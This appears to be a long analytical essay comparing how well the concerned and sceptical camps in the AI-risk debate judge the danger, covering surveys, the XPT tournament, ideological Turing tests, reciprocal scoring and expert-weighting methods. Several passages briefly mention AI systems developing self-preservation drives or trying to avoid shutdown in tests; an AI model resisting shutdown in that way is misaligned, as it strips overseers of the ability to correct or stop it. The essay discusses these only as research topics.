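Prizes for old technical discoveries rarely depend on a researcher's view of AI risk, but current publications can. Reviewers' opinions can affect the number of papers a researcher publishes, and so can the researcher's own choices. Someone who believes that more capable AI could kill everyone may refuse to help build it, and so never write the papers that attract the most citations. Someone equally worried may join a company to work on safety and publish little because the research is secret. A count of papers would underrate both. The bias can also favour the concerned camp, because a company or foundation that takes the risk seriously will hire and fund people who agree.

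Employers can also affect what people say. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Colleagues who shared his worries but kept their jobs may have said less in public. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem, which is a good reason to trust them more than a list of public statements.

### Who answers the surveys?

A self-selected sample can give almost any result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the risk was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median that AI researchers gave to a very similar question. The two surveys differed slightly in wording and date, but the main reason for the gap is surely that people who go to such events are already worried.

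AI Impacts tried to avoid this by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and offering most people $50, according to its *FAQ*. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest reply to the charge that worried people produced the result is that the median was still 5% among those who had barely thought about that impact.

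Some sceptics chose not to take the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined because many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In all, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them had answered and put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 10%, the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more would fall from 38% to 32%.

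The much larger number of people who never opened the survey could matter more. If people who would answer 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share of such people would be 23%. Nothing in the survey suggests a bias that large, but it remains possible because only 15% of those invited responded. The rival survey has the same weakness, since O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from only about 4% of the people they invited.

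#### Effective altruists in the XPT

According to the tournament's full report, 42% of the XPT's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended effective altruism meetups. The 42% figure covers experts on all subjects, so the share among the AI experts alone could be higher or lower.

A difference of this size could explain the whole gap between 0.38% and 3%, even if non-attendees in both groups held the same range of views. Suppose the 42% also holds for the AI experts, and that everyone who had attended a meetup gave an estimate above 3%. The median AI expert would then be a non-attendee who was more worried than 86% of the other non-attendees in that group (50/58). The median superforecaster would be more worried than only 55% of the other non-attendees in theirs (50/91).

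This is an extreme case, since some attendees surely gave low estimates. But it means we can't treat the gap as a measure of how expertise changes someone's view of the risk. The institute could check by publishing the median for AI experts who had never been to a meetup. If it is still close to 3%, recruitment through effective altruism explains little of the gap.

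## Can each side state the other side's view accurately?

No one seems to have directly tested how well the two camps in the AI debate understand each other. Two indirect measures favour opposite sides. AI experts who know the vocabulary of AI safety tend to be more worried, so some sceptics may be rejecting arguments they haven't looked at closely. But in the XPT, the people best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk, so some concerned people may misjudge what others think.

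### How does an ideological Turing test work?

In a Turing test, a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea in 2011 in Bet On It's *The Ideological Turing Test*. He was responding to Paul Krugman, another economist, who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Caplan, who is a libertarian, suggested a way to check:

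1. Caplan joins five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room.
2. Liberal readers question all six for an hour, then vote on which of them isn't really a liberal.
3. Krugman joins five libertarians with similar doctorates, and libertarian readers question them and vote.
4. Whoever fools more voters understands the other side better.

Voters who guessed at random would pick the impostor one time in six, so Caplan would pass if no more than about a sixth of voters picked him. He offered to bet that he would beat Krugman.

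Caplan calls the ability to pass an ideological Turing test "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He adds that a comparison is fair only between similar people, such as two academics in the same field. In the AI debate, it would prove little if a Turing Award winner described the opposing view better than an anonymous commenter did.

He also thinks the test provides evidence about whether a position is right. A position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely if nearly everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing. The second inference is risky, because people may study a position closely only if they already find it attractive.

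Failing the test is probably stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of good judges of AI risk could pass as a member of the other camp, and 60% of poor judges could. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, in favour of being a good judge, while a failure has a ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4, in favour of being a poor one. The ratio for a failure will be the larger of the two whenever most people can pass.

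### Can someone be fluent without being reliable?

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans used a similar test to study expertise. In their *imitation game*, a judge puts open-ended questions to a full expert and to someone who has only learned to talk like one, without knowing which is which. Collins and Evans call the second person's skill *interactional expertise*. Collins acquired this skill himself. According to Physics World's *spot the physicist*, he spent so long among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves that he could essentially pass as one.

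In their best-known experiment, colour-blind people imitated the experts, who were people with normal sight. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that judges couldn't tell the two groups apart just by talking to them about colour. Colour-blind people have spent their whole lives among people who talk about red and green, so they know what to say, but they still can't reliably tell a red wire from a green one.

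Someone can master the language of a field and still lack the skill it describes. A sceptic who passes as a concerned researcher has shown that she knows the arguments for concern, but not that she was right to reject them. A concerned person who explains perfectly why institutions usually adapt to new technology may still be bad at predicting whether they will adapt to AI.

A good forecaster can also fail the imitation game, because she may reach sensible probabilities from trends and past cases without ever learning how her opponents talk. Her forecasts might still be better than those of someone who passed. The game is therefore limited evidence of competence, whether someone passes or fails. It is mainly useful for identifying people who have rejected a view that hardly anyone holds.

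### How well do political opponents imitate each other?

Each side can usually state the other's view quite accurately. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or why they were a Republican. Half of them were pretending. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and guessed which were real. Writers and readers could earn a bonus for doing well.

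Readers did no better than chance, even on statements that claimed to come from their own party. Strong partisans were as convincing as moderates when they pretended to be the other side. Writers' predictions of their own success didn't correlate with the results. This matters for the AI debate, where people often say confidently that they understand their opponents.

The task may have been too easy. One reader of the post objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and that a paragraph isn't very different unless someone can ask questions about it. The fake statements did differ slightly from the real ones, since a statistical model could identify about 70% of them correctly.

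Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, used a different method in Britain. They recruited 100 people on each side of the disputes about Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each person gave three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated every reason.

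The researchers used two pass marks. A reason met the *absolute* mark if a genuine supporter of that position agreed or strongly agreed with it, and the *relative* mark if the supporter rated it at least as highly as supporters typically rated each other's reasons.

| People imitating their opponents | Passed the absolute mark | Passed the relative mark |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | 71% | 71% |
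| For vaccination | 49% | 54% |
| Against vaccination | 54% | 54% |
| Voted to leave the EU | 46% | 64% |
| Voted to remain | 44% | 66% |

On the absolute mark, vegans seem much worse than non-vegans at understanding the other side. But non-vegans rated even other non-vegans' reasons only 4.5 out of 7 on average, while vegans rated each other's reasons 6, so it is hard for anyone to write something that non-vegans will strongly endorse. The two groups did equally well on the relative mark, which allows for this. Brand and colleagues found no clear difference between the sides in the other two disputes either.

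The researchers had expected people who researched a topic or discussed it with opponents more often to do better, but found no evidence of this. People who passed tended to think better of their opponents, though the effect was small in the Brexit dispute, where 41% of those who passed and 38% of those who failed rejected the idea that the other side was ignorant.

Before anyone rated the reasons, the researchers removed insults and changed "they might be scared of needles" to "I am scared of needles". This favored the imitators, because some had evidently found it hard to write about their opponents without mocking them, and the mockery didn't lower their ratings.

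If the AI camps resembled these groups, both would pass at about the same rate, and the marker would not distinguish between them. But the camps may differ from these groups, because people in Britain heard the arguments about Brexit for years, while many AI researchers have never read a detailed case for AI risk. Results also vary by topic. Experimental History mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

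### Do AI experts know the concerned camp's ideas?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* has the best data on this. Severin Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 responded. He asked how familiar they were with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning:

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
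|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to want the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser | 77% |
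| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A basic way to predict a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Markov random fields | Statistical models of many linked variables | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on known data | 43% |

A more striking and often-quoted claim in the paper's abstract, that only 21% of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, contradicts the paper's own results. There, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it. Since 63% had at most heard of it, the remaining 16% knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and more if anyone in the 63% had.

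Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, with a margin of error from about −0.05 to −0.40 if all 111 people answered both questions. By the formula given earlier, if we pick two respondents at random, the one who knows the concept better will be more worried about 57% of the time.

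Other answers followed the same pattern. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

#### What the correlation can't show

A few safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. They made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. On a five-point scale, they rated their agreement that people overstate the risks at 1.57 on average, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. If they were also more familiar with instrumental convergence by the same margin, the correlation across the sample would be about −0.17 even if familiarity and worry were unrelated within either group. The survey would then mainly show that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary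 and are worried about AI.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. One part of his survey counts slightly against this. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read, which included the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the case for concern and a news article that didn't mention the risk. Respondents' opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. But only 87 people got past this stage, and a few minutes' reading adds little familiarity.

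Knowing a term is also different from being able to state a view. Although 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the concept predicts, so some respondents must have accepted the idea without being familiar with the term. Others may recognise the term but explain the idea badly.

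In a written answer about the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent cited the idea that AI would develop consciousness and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". The usual argument for concern doesn't require consciousness, so anyone who rejects it for this reason has rejected a different argument. Another respondent complained that people assume the warnings are only about today's language models. But these are selected quotations, so we can't tell from them how common such misunderstandings are.

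The survey also tested knowledge of only one side's ideas. Safety researchers knew some machine learning concepts, especially Markov random fields, less well than other respondents, but these concepts aren't arguments against AI risk. To compare the two sides fairly, Field would also have had to ask concerned respondents about sceptical arguments, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places or the slow spread of earlier technologies.

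### Why would anyone score predictions of other people's predictions?

To reward careful work on questions about 2050 or 2100, the XPT's organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which scores forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had proposed dividing people with strong forecasting records into two teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median.

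Suppose the five members of one team put the chance of some disaster by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 30%. Their median is 3%. On the other team, Ben predicts that the median will be 2% and Ana predicts 10%. Ben's squared error is (0.02 − 0.03)², or 0.0001, and Ana's is (0.10 − 0.03)², or 0.0049, so Ben gets the better score. Both predictions can be scored the same day instead of in 2100.

The aim is to reward careful study rather than conformity. If you expect the other team to study the question carefully and report what they find, the best way to predict their answer is to do the same. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all write 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is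 stable because anyone who departed from it alone would lose the prize. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, they can win only by all writing 500 million.

#### The method assumes that forecasters trust each other

A simplified version of the paper's mathematical model shows where this reasoning can fail. A forecaster wants her answer *f* to be close both to the truth and to the other team's average. Let *T* be her best estimate of the truth, *O* the average she expects from the others, and *a* and *b* the importance she gives to each. If she loses in proportion to the squared distance from each, her best answer is

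*f* = (*aT* + *bO*) / (*a* + *b*).

If she thinks the others are unbiased, she expects their average answer to equal her own estimate of the risk. Then *O* = *T*, the formula gives *f* = *T*, and she reports what she believes. But if she thinks the risk is 20%, expects the others to average 2%, and cares equally about both aims, her best answer is 11%, which is neither her own estimate nor the average she expects from them.

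The argument works only if forecasters more or less accept each other as peers, and the two AI camps don't. The paper proposes recruiting people whose records are so good that nobody would expect them to be biased. The XPT's organisers instead asked participants to give their own forecasts and, separately, to predict what others would say. This gives them less reason to distort their own forecasts, and we can also use the predictions as a marker of how well participants understand other people's views.

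The paper discusses a related problem with private information. A forecaster who has found an obscure but important article has a reason to ignore it if she thinks the other team has missed it. A large team is unlikely to miss it. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a large team doesn't help if everyone has read an argument and only a few have seen why it matters, which is what each AI camp tends to think about its own best arguments.

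#### Does it produce accurate forecasts?

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast things like Covid-19 cases and oil prices for the end of the month. One group could win $100 for accuracy, and another for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that a random draw would decide who got the money. The main measure used standardised errors, with lower scores being better:

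| Group | Median error score |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Random prize | −0.34 |
| 17 superforecasters, rewarded for accuracy | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring worked almost exactly as well as ordinary scoring on this measure. It did slightly worse on a second measure that also accounted for people's ranges.

This experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to make careful forecasts, but not that those who best predict other people's forecasts are also the best forecasters, which an onlooker would need to know to compare the camps. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues expect the two skills to be closely related on short-range questions. But they advise treating such measures "warily, as imperfect proxies", and trusting them only if they prove useful in practice, for example by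 predicting objective results.

### Who predicted the others best in the XPT?

Sceptical participants did. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that those who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This held among both the experts and the superforecasters. The differences on AI were large:

| Forecast for 2100 | Median of whole group | Median of the fifth who predicted others best |
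|---|---|---|
| AI experts: AI kills over 10% of humanity | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters: AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% |

In both rows, the best predictors' estimate is about a quarter of the whole group's. However, fewer than 90 experts took part across all subjects, so a fifth of the AI experts is only a few people.

The superforecasters also predicted other people's forecasts better than the experts did. In their 2025 article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. These believers seem to have thought their view was more common than it was.

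These points count in the sceptics' favour. People who disagree with almost everyone should at least know it, because otherwise they can't ask themselves why. Someone who thinks most informed people share her alarm has less reason to check her reasoning.

But the superforecasters' lead came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they could have known roughly what their colleagues would say without being better judges of anything else.

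One can also read this result more favourably to the superforecasters. They predicted the experts as well as the experts predicted each other, but the experts didn't predict the superforecasters as well as the superforecasters predicted each other. In Caplan's terms, the superforecasters could pass for members of the other group, and the experts fell just short. But it may not have been hard to match the experts' knowledge of their own group, since they came from several fields and many had probably never met.

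#### Did the scoring favour low estimates?

Squared error, which the 2021 paper proposed, penalizes a guess that is too high more than one that is too low by the same factor. Suppose a group's median is 3%. A guess of 30% is ten times too high and has a squared error of 0.0729. A guess of 0.3% is ten times too low, but its squared error is 0.0007, a hundred times smaller. If people tend to assume that others think roughly as they do, worried people will guess too high and unworried people will guess too low, but only the worried people will receive a large penalty.

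If the XPT's scores depended on squared error, the scoring method could explain some of the link between good prediction and low estimates. The institute could check by comparing ratios instead, which would count overestimates and underestimates equally. Strong believers would still have overestimated others' forecasts, but the comparison might show that confident sceptics underestimated them just as badly.

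#### Were the best predictors also more accurate?

The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other people's forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that they were no more accurate overall on questions that have since resolved, and less accurate on the AI benchmarks. Individual accuracy also had almost no correlation with estimates of the risk, whereas people who were better at predicting others clearly tended to give lower estimates. This suggests that the link comes mostly from something other than general forecasting skill, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest contribution.

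### Why do the two measures favour opposite camps?

Each measure favors people close to the group that supplies the right answers. Field took his safety concepts from the AI safety literature, which people worried about AI risk are more likely to read. In the XPT, the right answers were other participants' forecasts, which were mostly low, so participants with low estimates could do well just by assuming others agreed with them.

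The two measures also test different kinds of knowledge. Someone may be able to explain why an advanced AI might resist being switched off, but not know how many people find this convincing. Someone else may know that most forecasters put the risk below 1%, but be unable to explain the argument they reject.

The same experience could produce both results. A person who spends years among AI safety researchers will learn their concepts thoroughly. She will also hear high estimates of the risk all the time, and may come to think they are more common than they are. She would then do well on Field's questions and badly on the XPT's.

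So both results can be true. Sceptics may often know too little about the arguments for concern, while concerned people may often overestimate how many others accept them. Neither result shows whether concerned people can state the sceptics' arguments.

### What would a proper test look like?

No one seems to have published a blind ideological Turing test on AI risk. The closest thing is probably the 2023 study that brought sceptics and concerned participants together, but its organisers didn't test whether members of one camp could pass for members of the other.

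About 100 people from each camp would take part as authors. The concerned would be people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, and the sceptics would be people who put it below 1%. The organisers would match the camps by field and seniority, as Caplan recommends, and leave out famous people because the judges might recognise their opinions.

To test this, each author would give two 20-minute interviews in random order, one as themselves and one as a member of the other camp. The interviewer wouldn't know which was genuine and would ask follow-up questions, since a prepared 100-word statement is too easy to fake. Judges would read transcripts so that an author's voice or face couldn't reveal which interview was genuine.

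Authors who imitate a sceptic would need to know which kind. Some sceptics think present methods will stall, and others expect very capable AI but think society will cope. The organisers could assign each author one of these positions at random and give the transcript to judges who hold that position.

Sceptics would judge the transcripts that claim to come from sceptics, and concerned people would judge the rest. Half of each judge's transcripts would be genuine. The judges would decide only whether each speaker really belonged to their camp, without rating the arguments.

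The pass mark should be relative, because sceptics who disagree with each other may reject many genuine sceptics, as happened with the non-vegans, and this shouldn't count against the concerned authors. A camp would pass if we could be confident that the judges' acceptance rate for its imitations was at most 15 percentage points below their rate for genuine interviews. With 100 authors in each camp, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so an observed gap of 7 points or less would be a pass.

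The test needs roughly 100 authors from each camp. Comparing the camps requires four acceptance rates, for genuine and imitated interviews in each direction. If each rate is near 50%, detecting a 15-point difference between the camps' gaps takes about 7.84 × (4 × 0.25) / 0.15², or 348, independent judgements per rate. But judges of the same transcript will tend to agree. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2, ten verdicts are equivalent to only 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 3.6, independent ones, so the test needs about 98 transcripts of each kind. If every judge read 16 transcripts, each camp would also need 125 judges. With only eleven authors in each camp, as in the 2023 study, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 45 points or more.

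The authors should also predict the other camp's median estimate, and the organisers should score each prediction by its ratio to the actual median. This would show whether those who can state the other side's arguments also know how worried its members are.

#### Keeping chatbots out

Participants in the American experiment wrote their statements in 2019, before ChatGPT. Today anyone could ask a chatbot for a convincing statement of either view, and judges couldn't reliably tell. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, they took it for the human 73% of the time. In *A moral Turing test*'s experiments (2026), people tried to tell whether a human or a language model had written the justification for a choice. They did better than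 chance, but were right less than 75% of the time.

If authors could work alone at home, the test would partly measure their willingness to cheat. Supervised interviews without devices or notes would largely prevent cheating. Authors could still practise with a chatbot beforehand, but anyone who learned the other side's arguments that way would still know them.

The organisers should also include some interviews with a chatbot among the transcripts, with the chatbot playing a sceptic in half of them and a concerned person in the other half. If judges accept these as often as genuine ones, a system can pass for either side by learning what people in each camp say, whether or not it estimates the risk well. A human author's pass would then be weaker evidence of good judgement.

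## What follows when the markers are weighed together?

None of the markers clearly shows that one camp judges AI risk better than the other. A few modestly favor one camp or the other, but they roughly cancel out.

| Marker | Independence | Validity | Camp difference | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all resolved XPT questions | High | Low to moderate | None found | Neither |
| Accuracy on AI benchmarks | High | Disputed | Modest | Concerned |
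| Individuals' predictions about scaling | Medium | Disputed | Unknown | Perhaps concerned |
| Publications, citations and prizes | High for old prizes, lower for recent papers | Very low | Small | Neither |
| Knowing AI safety concepts | Medium | Unknown | Modest | Concerned |
| Predicting other people's forecasts | High | Unknown | Fairly large | Sceptical |
| Passing as a member of the other camp | Fairly high | Probably low | Nobody has measured it | Unknown |

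These ratings are rough judgements. The fourth column is the least reliable because much of the evidence compares experts with superforecasters rather than one camp with the other. No marker scores well on both validity and camp difference. The camps differ most in how well they predict other people's forecasts, and nobody knows whether people with that skill also have good judgement about catastrophe.

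### A worked example

Suppose an onlooker starts with even odds on which camp judges the risk better. The likelihood ratios below are invented only to illustrate the method.

| Result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Experts did better on AI benchmarks | 1.3 for the concerned |
| Worried people know AI safety concepts better | 1.2 for the concerned |
| People with low estimates predicted others better | 1.5 for the sceptics |
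| Overall accuracy and credentials barely differ | 1 |

The combined ratio is 1.3 × 1.2 / 1.5, or 1.04, so she should now be 51% confident that the concerned camp judges better.

If she then adds the concerned camp's successful predictions about scaling, with a ratio of 1.2, her confidence rises to about 56%. But those predictions succeeded largely because language models improved quickly, which is also why the experts did better on benchmarks. Once she knows about the benchmarks, she should expect the concerned camp to look good on scaling whichever camp is the better judge. If the chance of that is 90% when the concerned camp is the better judge and 88% when the other camp is, the predictions add a ratio of only 1.02, and her confidence stays close to 51%.

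Double counting can produce a confident answer in either direction. If she counts four benchmark results separately, at 1.3 each, she will be 70% confident in the concerned camp. A sceptic could instead split the results on predicting others into three: superforecasters did it better than experts, the best predictors gave low estimates, and strong believers overestimated how many people agreed with them. Counting each at 1.5 makes her 68% confident in the sceptical camp.

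Her confidence also depends on how much she thinks benchmarks matter. If she gives the benchmark result a ratio of 2, she would be 62% confident in the concerned camp, but with a ratio of 1.05 she would be only 46% confident.

### Can tests replace guesses about weights?

Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to base such weights on performance in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe this *classical model*, which analysts have used in fields such as volcanology, public health and investment banking. It weights individual experts, not camps, and works like this:

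1. Analysts write *target questions*, which they need experts to answer, and usually about ten *calibration questions*. The analysts know the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, every expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer.
3. The analysts work out each expert's *statistical accuracy*, which is the chance that someone with well-judged ranges would do at least this badly through bad luck.
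4. They also give each expert an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. They multiply the two scores, drop experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff, and use the products to weight the remaining experts' answers to the target questions.
6. They score the weighted combination on the calibration questions, and compare it with a combination that weights everyone equally.

Here is a simplified example with ten calibration questions and a cutoff of 0.05. (The full model also checks how many answers fall on each side of the middle estimates, and looks for the best cutoff.)

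| Expert | Answers outside the 90% range | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 | 82% |
| B | 3 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 | 18% |
| C | 5 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.005 | 0% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but gets no weight, because half the correct answers fell outside them. If A, B and C put the chance of a disaster at 5%, 1% and 30%, the weighted estimate is 4.3%, while a plain average is 12%.

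#### How well does it work?

The strongest argument for testing experts is that many of them do badly. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with about 320 experts. Only 87 scored above 0.05 for statistical accuracy, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In one study, nine well-qualified specialists on the Great Lakes answered thirteen calibration questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs. The best scored 0.45 and the worst about one in a billion.

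Other ways of weighting experts have done poorly. Weighting by citations can produce combined judgments with "unacceptably low" accuracy, according to one study that Colson and Cooke cite. In a review of six panels, experts' ratings of each other correlated with experience and publications but not with performance. This is another reason not to rely on LeCun's test of peer-reviewed publications.

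In the Great Lakes study, the performance-weighted combination scored 0.928 and the equally weighted one 0.044. Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. But the analysts had used the same questions to set and test the weights, which makes the method look better than it is. A fairer check sets the weights with some of the calibration questions and tests them on the rest. Performance weights do less well on this check, and Colson and Cooke call the drop an "out-of-sample penalty".

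Ten questions are also too few to expose overconfidence reliably. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of missing two or fewer, and would then appear reasonably well calibrated. In more than a third of the 33 studies, the model gave one expert all the weight, which few people in either camp would accept as a way to settle the dispute over AI risk.

#### Why are test questions hard to find for AI risk?

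Calibration questions should be closely related to the target. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people and their scores don't predict how well they do in their own field. Colson and Cooke's ideal target is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which researchers could measure in principle and may already have measured in other organisms. Nobody has comparable measurements for an AI catastrophe.

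Questions about AI benchmarks are closer to the subject than questions about the population of Venice, but they test only judgement about capability. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together. If one surprise affects all ten benchmarks, an expert with well-judged ranges could have up to a one in ten chance of missing every answer. The model treats the questions as independent, so it would calculate that chance as one in ten billion and give her no weight.

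Colson and Cooke also note that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. If nobody can predict how people and governments would respond to dangerous AI, neither the sceptics nor the concerned can claim special skill at predicting it.

Analysts could improve on benchmarks by asking about unpublished data, such as how often an AI system tried to avoid shutdown in tests whose results evaluators hadn't yet released, or how many incidents companies reported to a regulator in the last quarter. These questions would cover goals, safeguards and human responses as well as capability. But they would still concern small, early events, and a critic who thinks such events have little to do with catastrophe will reject any weights based on the answers.

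### Who chooses the markers?

Each camp can favour the markers on which it does well. A concerned person can say that forecasts of AI progress matter most because capability drives the danger, while a sceptic can say that anyone who doesn't know what other informed people think is out of touch. Both may be sincere, since they disagree about where the danger comes from.

Favourable markers are easy to find even when the camps are equally good judges. If ten independent markers are each equally likely to favour either camp, there is an 89% chance that *both* camps will have at least three in their favour.

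The obvious remedy is for both camps to agree on the markers and their weights before anyone knows the results, so that neither can drop a marker after losing on it. For example, they could agree that a future tournament on forecasting AI incidents will count as a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of whichever camp does better.

If the camps can't agree on how far a marker should shift the odds, each could publish its own figure. Suppose the concerned camp says a factor of 2 and the sceptics say 1.1. If the sceptics do better on the marker, the concerned must halve their odds that they are the better judges. If the concerned do better, sceptics who favoured their own side by 10 to 1 need only move to about 9 to 1. A camp that exaggerates a marker's importance must therefore revise its odds further if it does badly on it.

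That deterrent works only if nobody knows who will win, but both camps already know roughly how they did on most of the existing markers. The remedy also can't show that the chosen weights are right. In the classical model, analysts can check weights against known answers, but the camps would have to agree on weights for a question nobody can answer yet.

It would help if people outside both camps proposed the list. Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, argues that good judges of who counts as a peer are hard to find, and people with a stake in the answer are unlikely to be among them.

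#### Does scrutiny of credibility crowd out argument?

One reader of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* objected that because Yudkowsky had set out his arguments at length, critics should answer them rather than attack his credibility. The reader feared that a community that accepted such attacks would stop learning from disagreement.

In the discussion that followed, someone partly agreed, and suggested that a community was probably unhealthy if its most engaged members gave track records more than a fifth of the space they gave to the arguments. But someone less involved, with only ten hours to think about the risks of nanotechnology, can't learn enough chemistry to judge the arguments, and may do better to spend most of that time finding out whom to trust.

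This is a reasonable division of labour as long as the onlooker is still learning from the markers. If several hours of comparing records have moved her estimate only from 50% to 51%, she will probably learn more by spending the next few hours reading the best case on each side.

### Does finding no difference make the camps peers?

An onlooker who ends up at 51% can't conclude from this that the camps are peers, because a lack of evidence that they differ doesn't show that they are equal.

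The XPT's gap of 0.18 standard deviations in overall accuracy has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the true gap could easily be zero or 0.4. To show that two camps differ by less than 0.2 in either direction, researchers would need about 525 people from each, even if the true gap were zero.

Equal scores on a marker are also weak evidence that two people have equally good judgement about AI risk. If the marker has a correlation of 0.3 with that judgement, two people with identical scores will typically differ in it by about 95% as much as two people picked at random.

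#### A best guess isn't confidence

Worsnip (2014), in *Disagreement about Disagreement?*, points out that philosophers use "believing someone to be your peer" in two senses. It can mean that your best estimate of their reliability equals your estimate of your own, or that you are confident the two of you are about equally reliable, which takes much more evidence. The onlooker's 51% supports only a best estimate.

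Worsnip thinks the firmness of these estimates affects how you should respond to disagreement. Suppose you know that you are right 90% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question. A stranger is right 85%, 90% or 95% of the time, and you have no idea which. Your best estimate for her is also 90%. Then she disagrees with you. The chance of that disagreement was 22% if she is right 85% of the time, but only 14% if she is right 95% of the time, so your estimate of her reliability should fall slightly, to 89.3%. If you had thought her rate was equally likely to be 80% or 100%, your estimate would fall further, to 85.6%.

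You may sometimes trust yourself more than a stranger who seemed just as reliable before you disagreed. In Worsnip's extreme example, a philosopher at a conference tells you that disguised lizards run the world's governments. You knew almost nothing about him, so you can lower your opinion of his reliability a lot.

A member of either AI camp may know her own colleagues well and the other side hardly at all, but this helps her only if she has good evidence of how accurate her colleagues are on questions like this one. Neither camp has a record of judging AI catastrophes, so new evidence should easily change her estimates of both camps' accuracy. On Worsnip's account, when two equal estimates are equally easy to change, a disagreement gives no reason to lower one more than the other.

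#### Are there any real peers?

King (2012) argues in *Disagreement* that people rarely have good reason to think an opponent is their peer on a complex question. They would need the same evidence as the opponent, an equal ability to respond to it, and good grounds to believe that both conditions hold. He imagines two philosophers who read the same books, attend the same conferences and keep matching logs of the hours they spend thinking about free will. Hardly anyone does this much, and although the participants in the 2023 study came closer than most by reading and debating for eight weeks, they brought years of different experience to it.

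King objects to relaxing the definition of peers to include near-equals, because a small difference in evidence can matter a great deal. If two detectives share every clue except the one that proves the defendant's guilt, the detective who has that clue can ignore the other's doubts.

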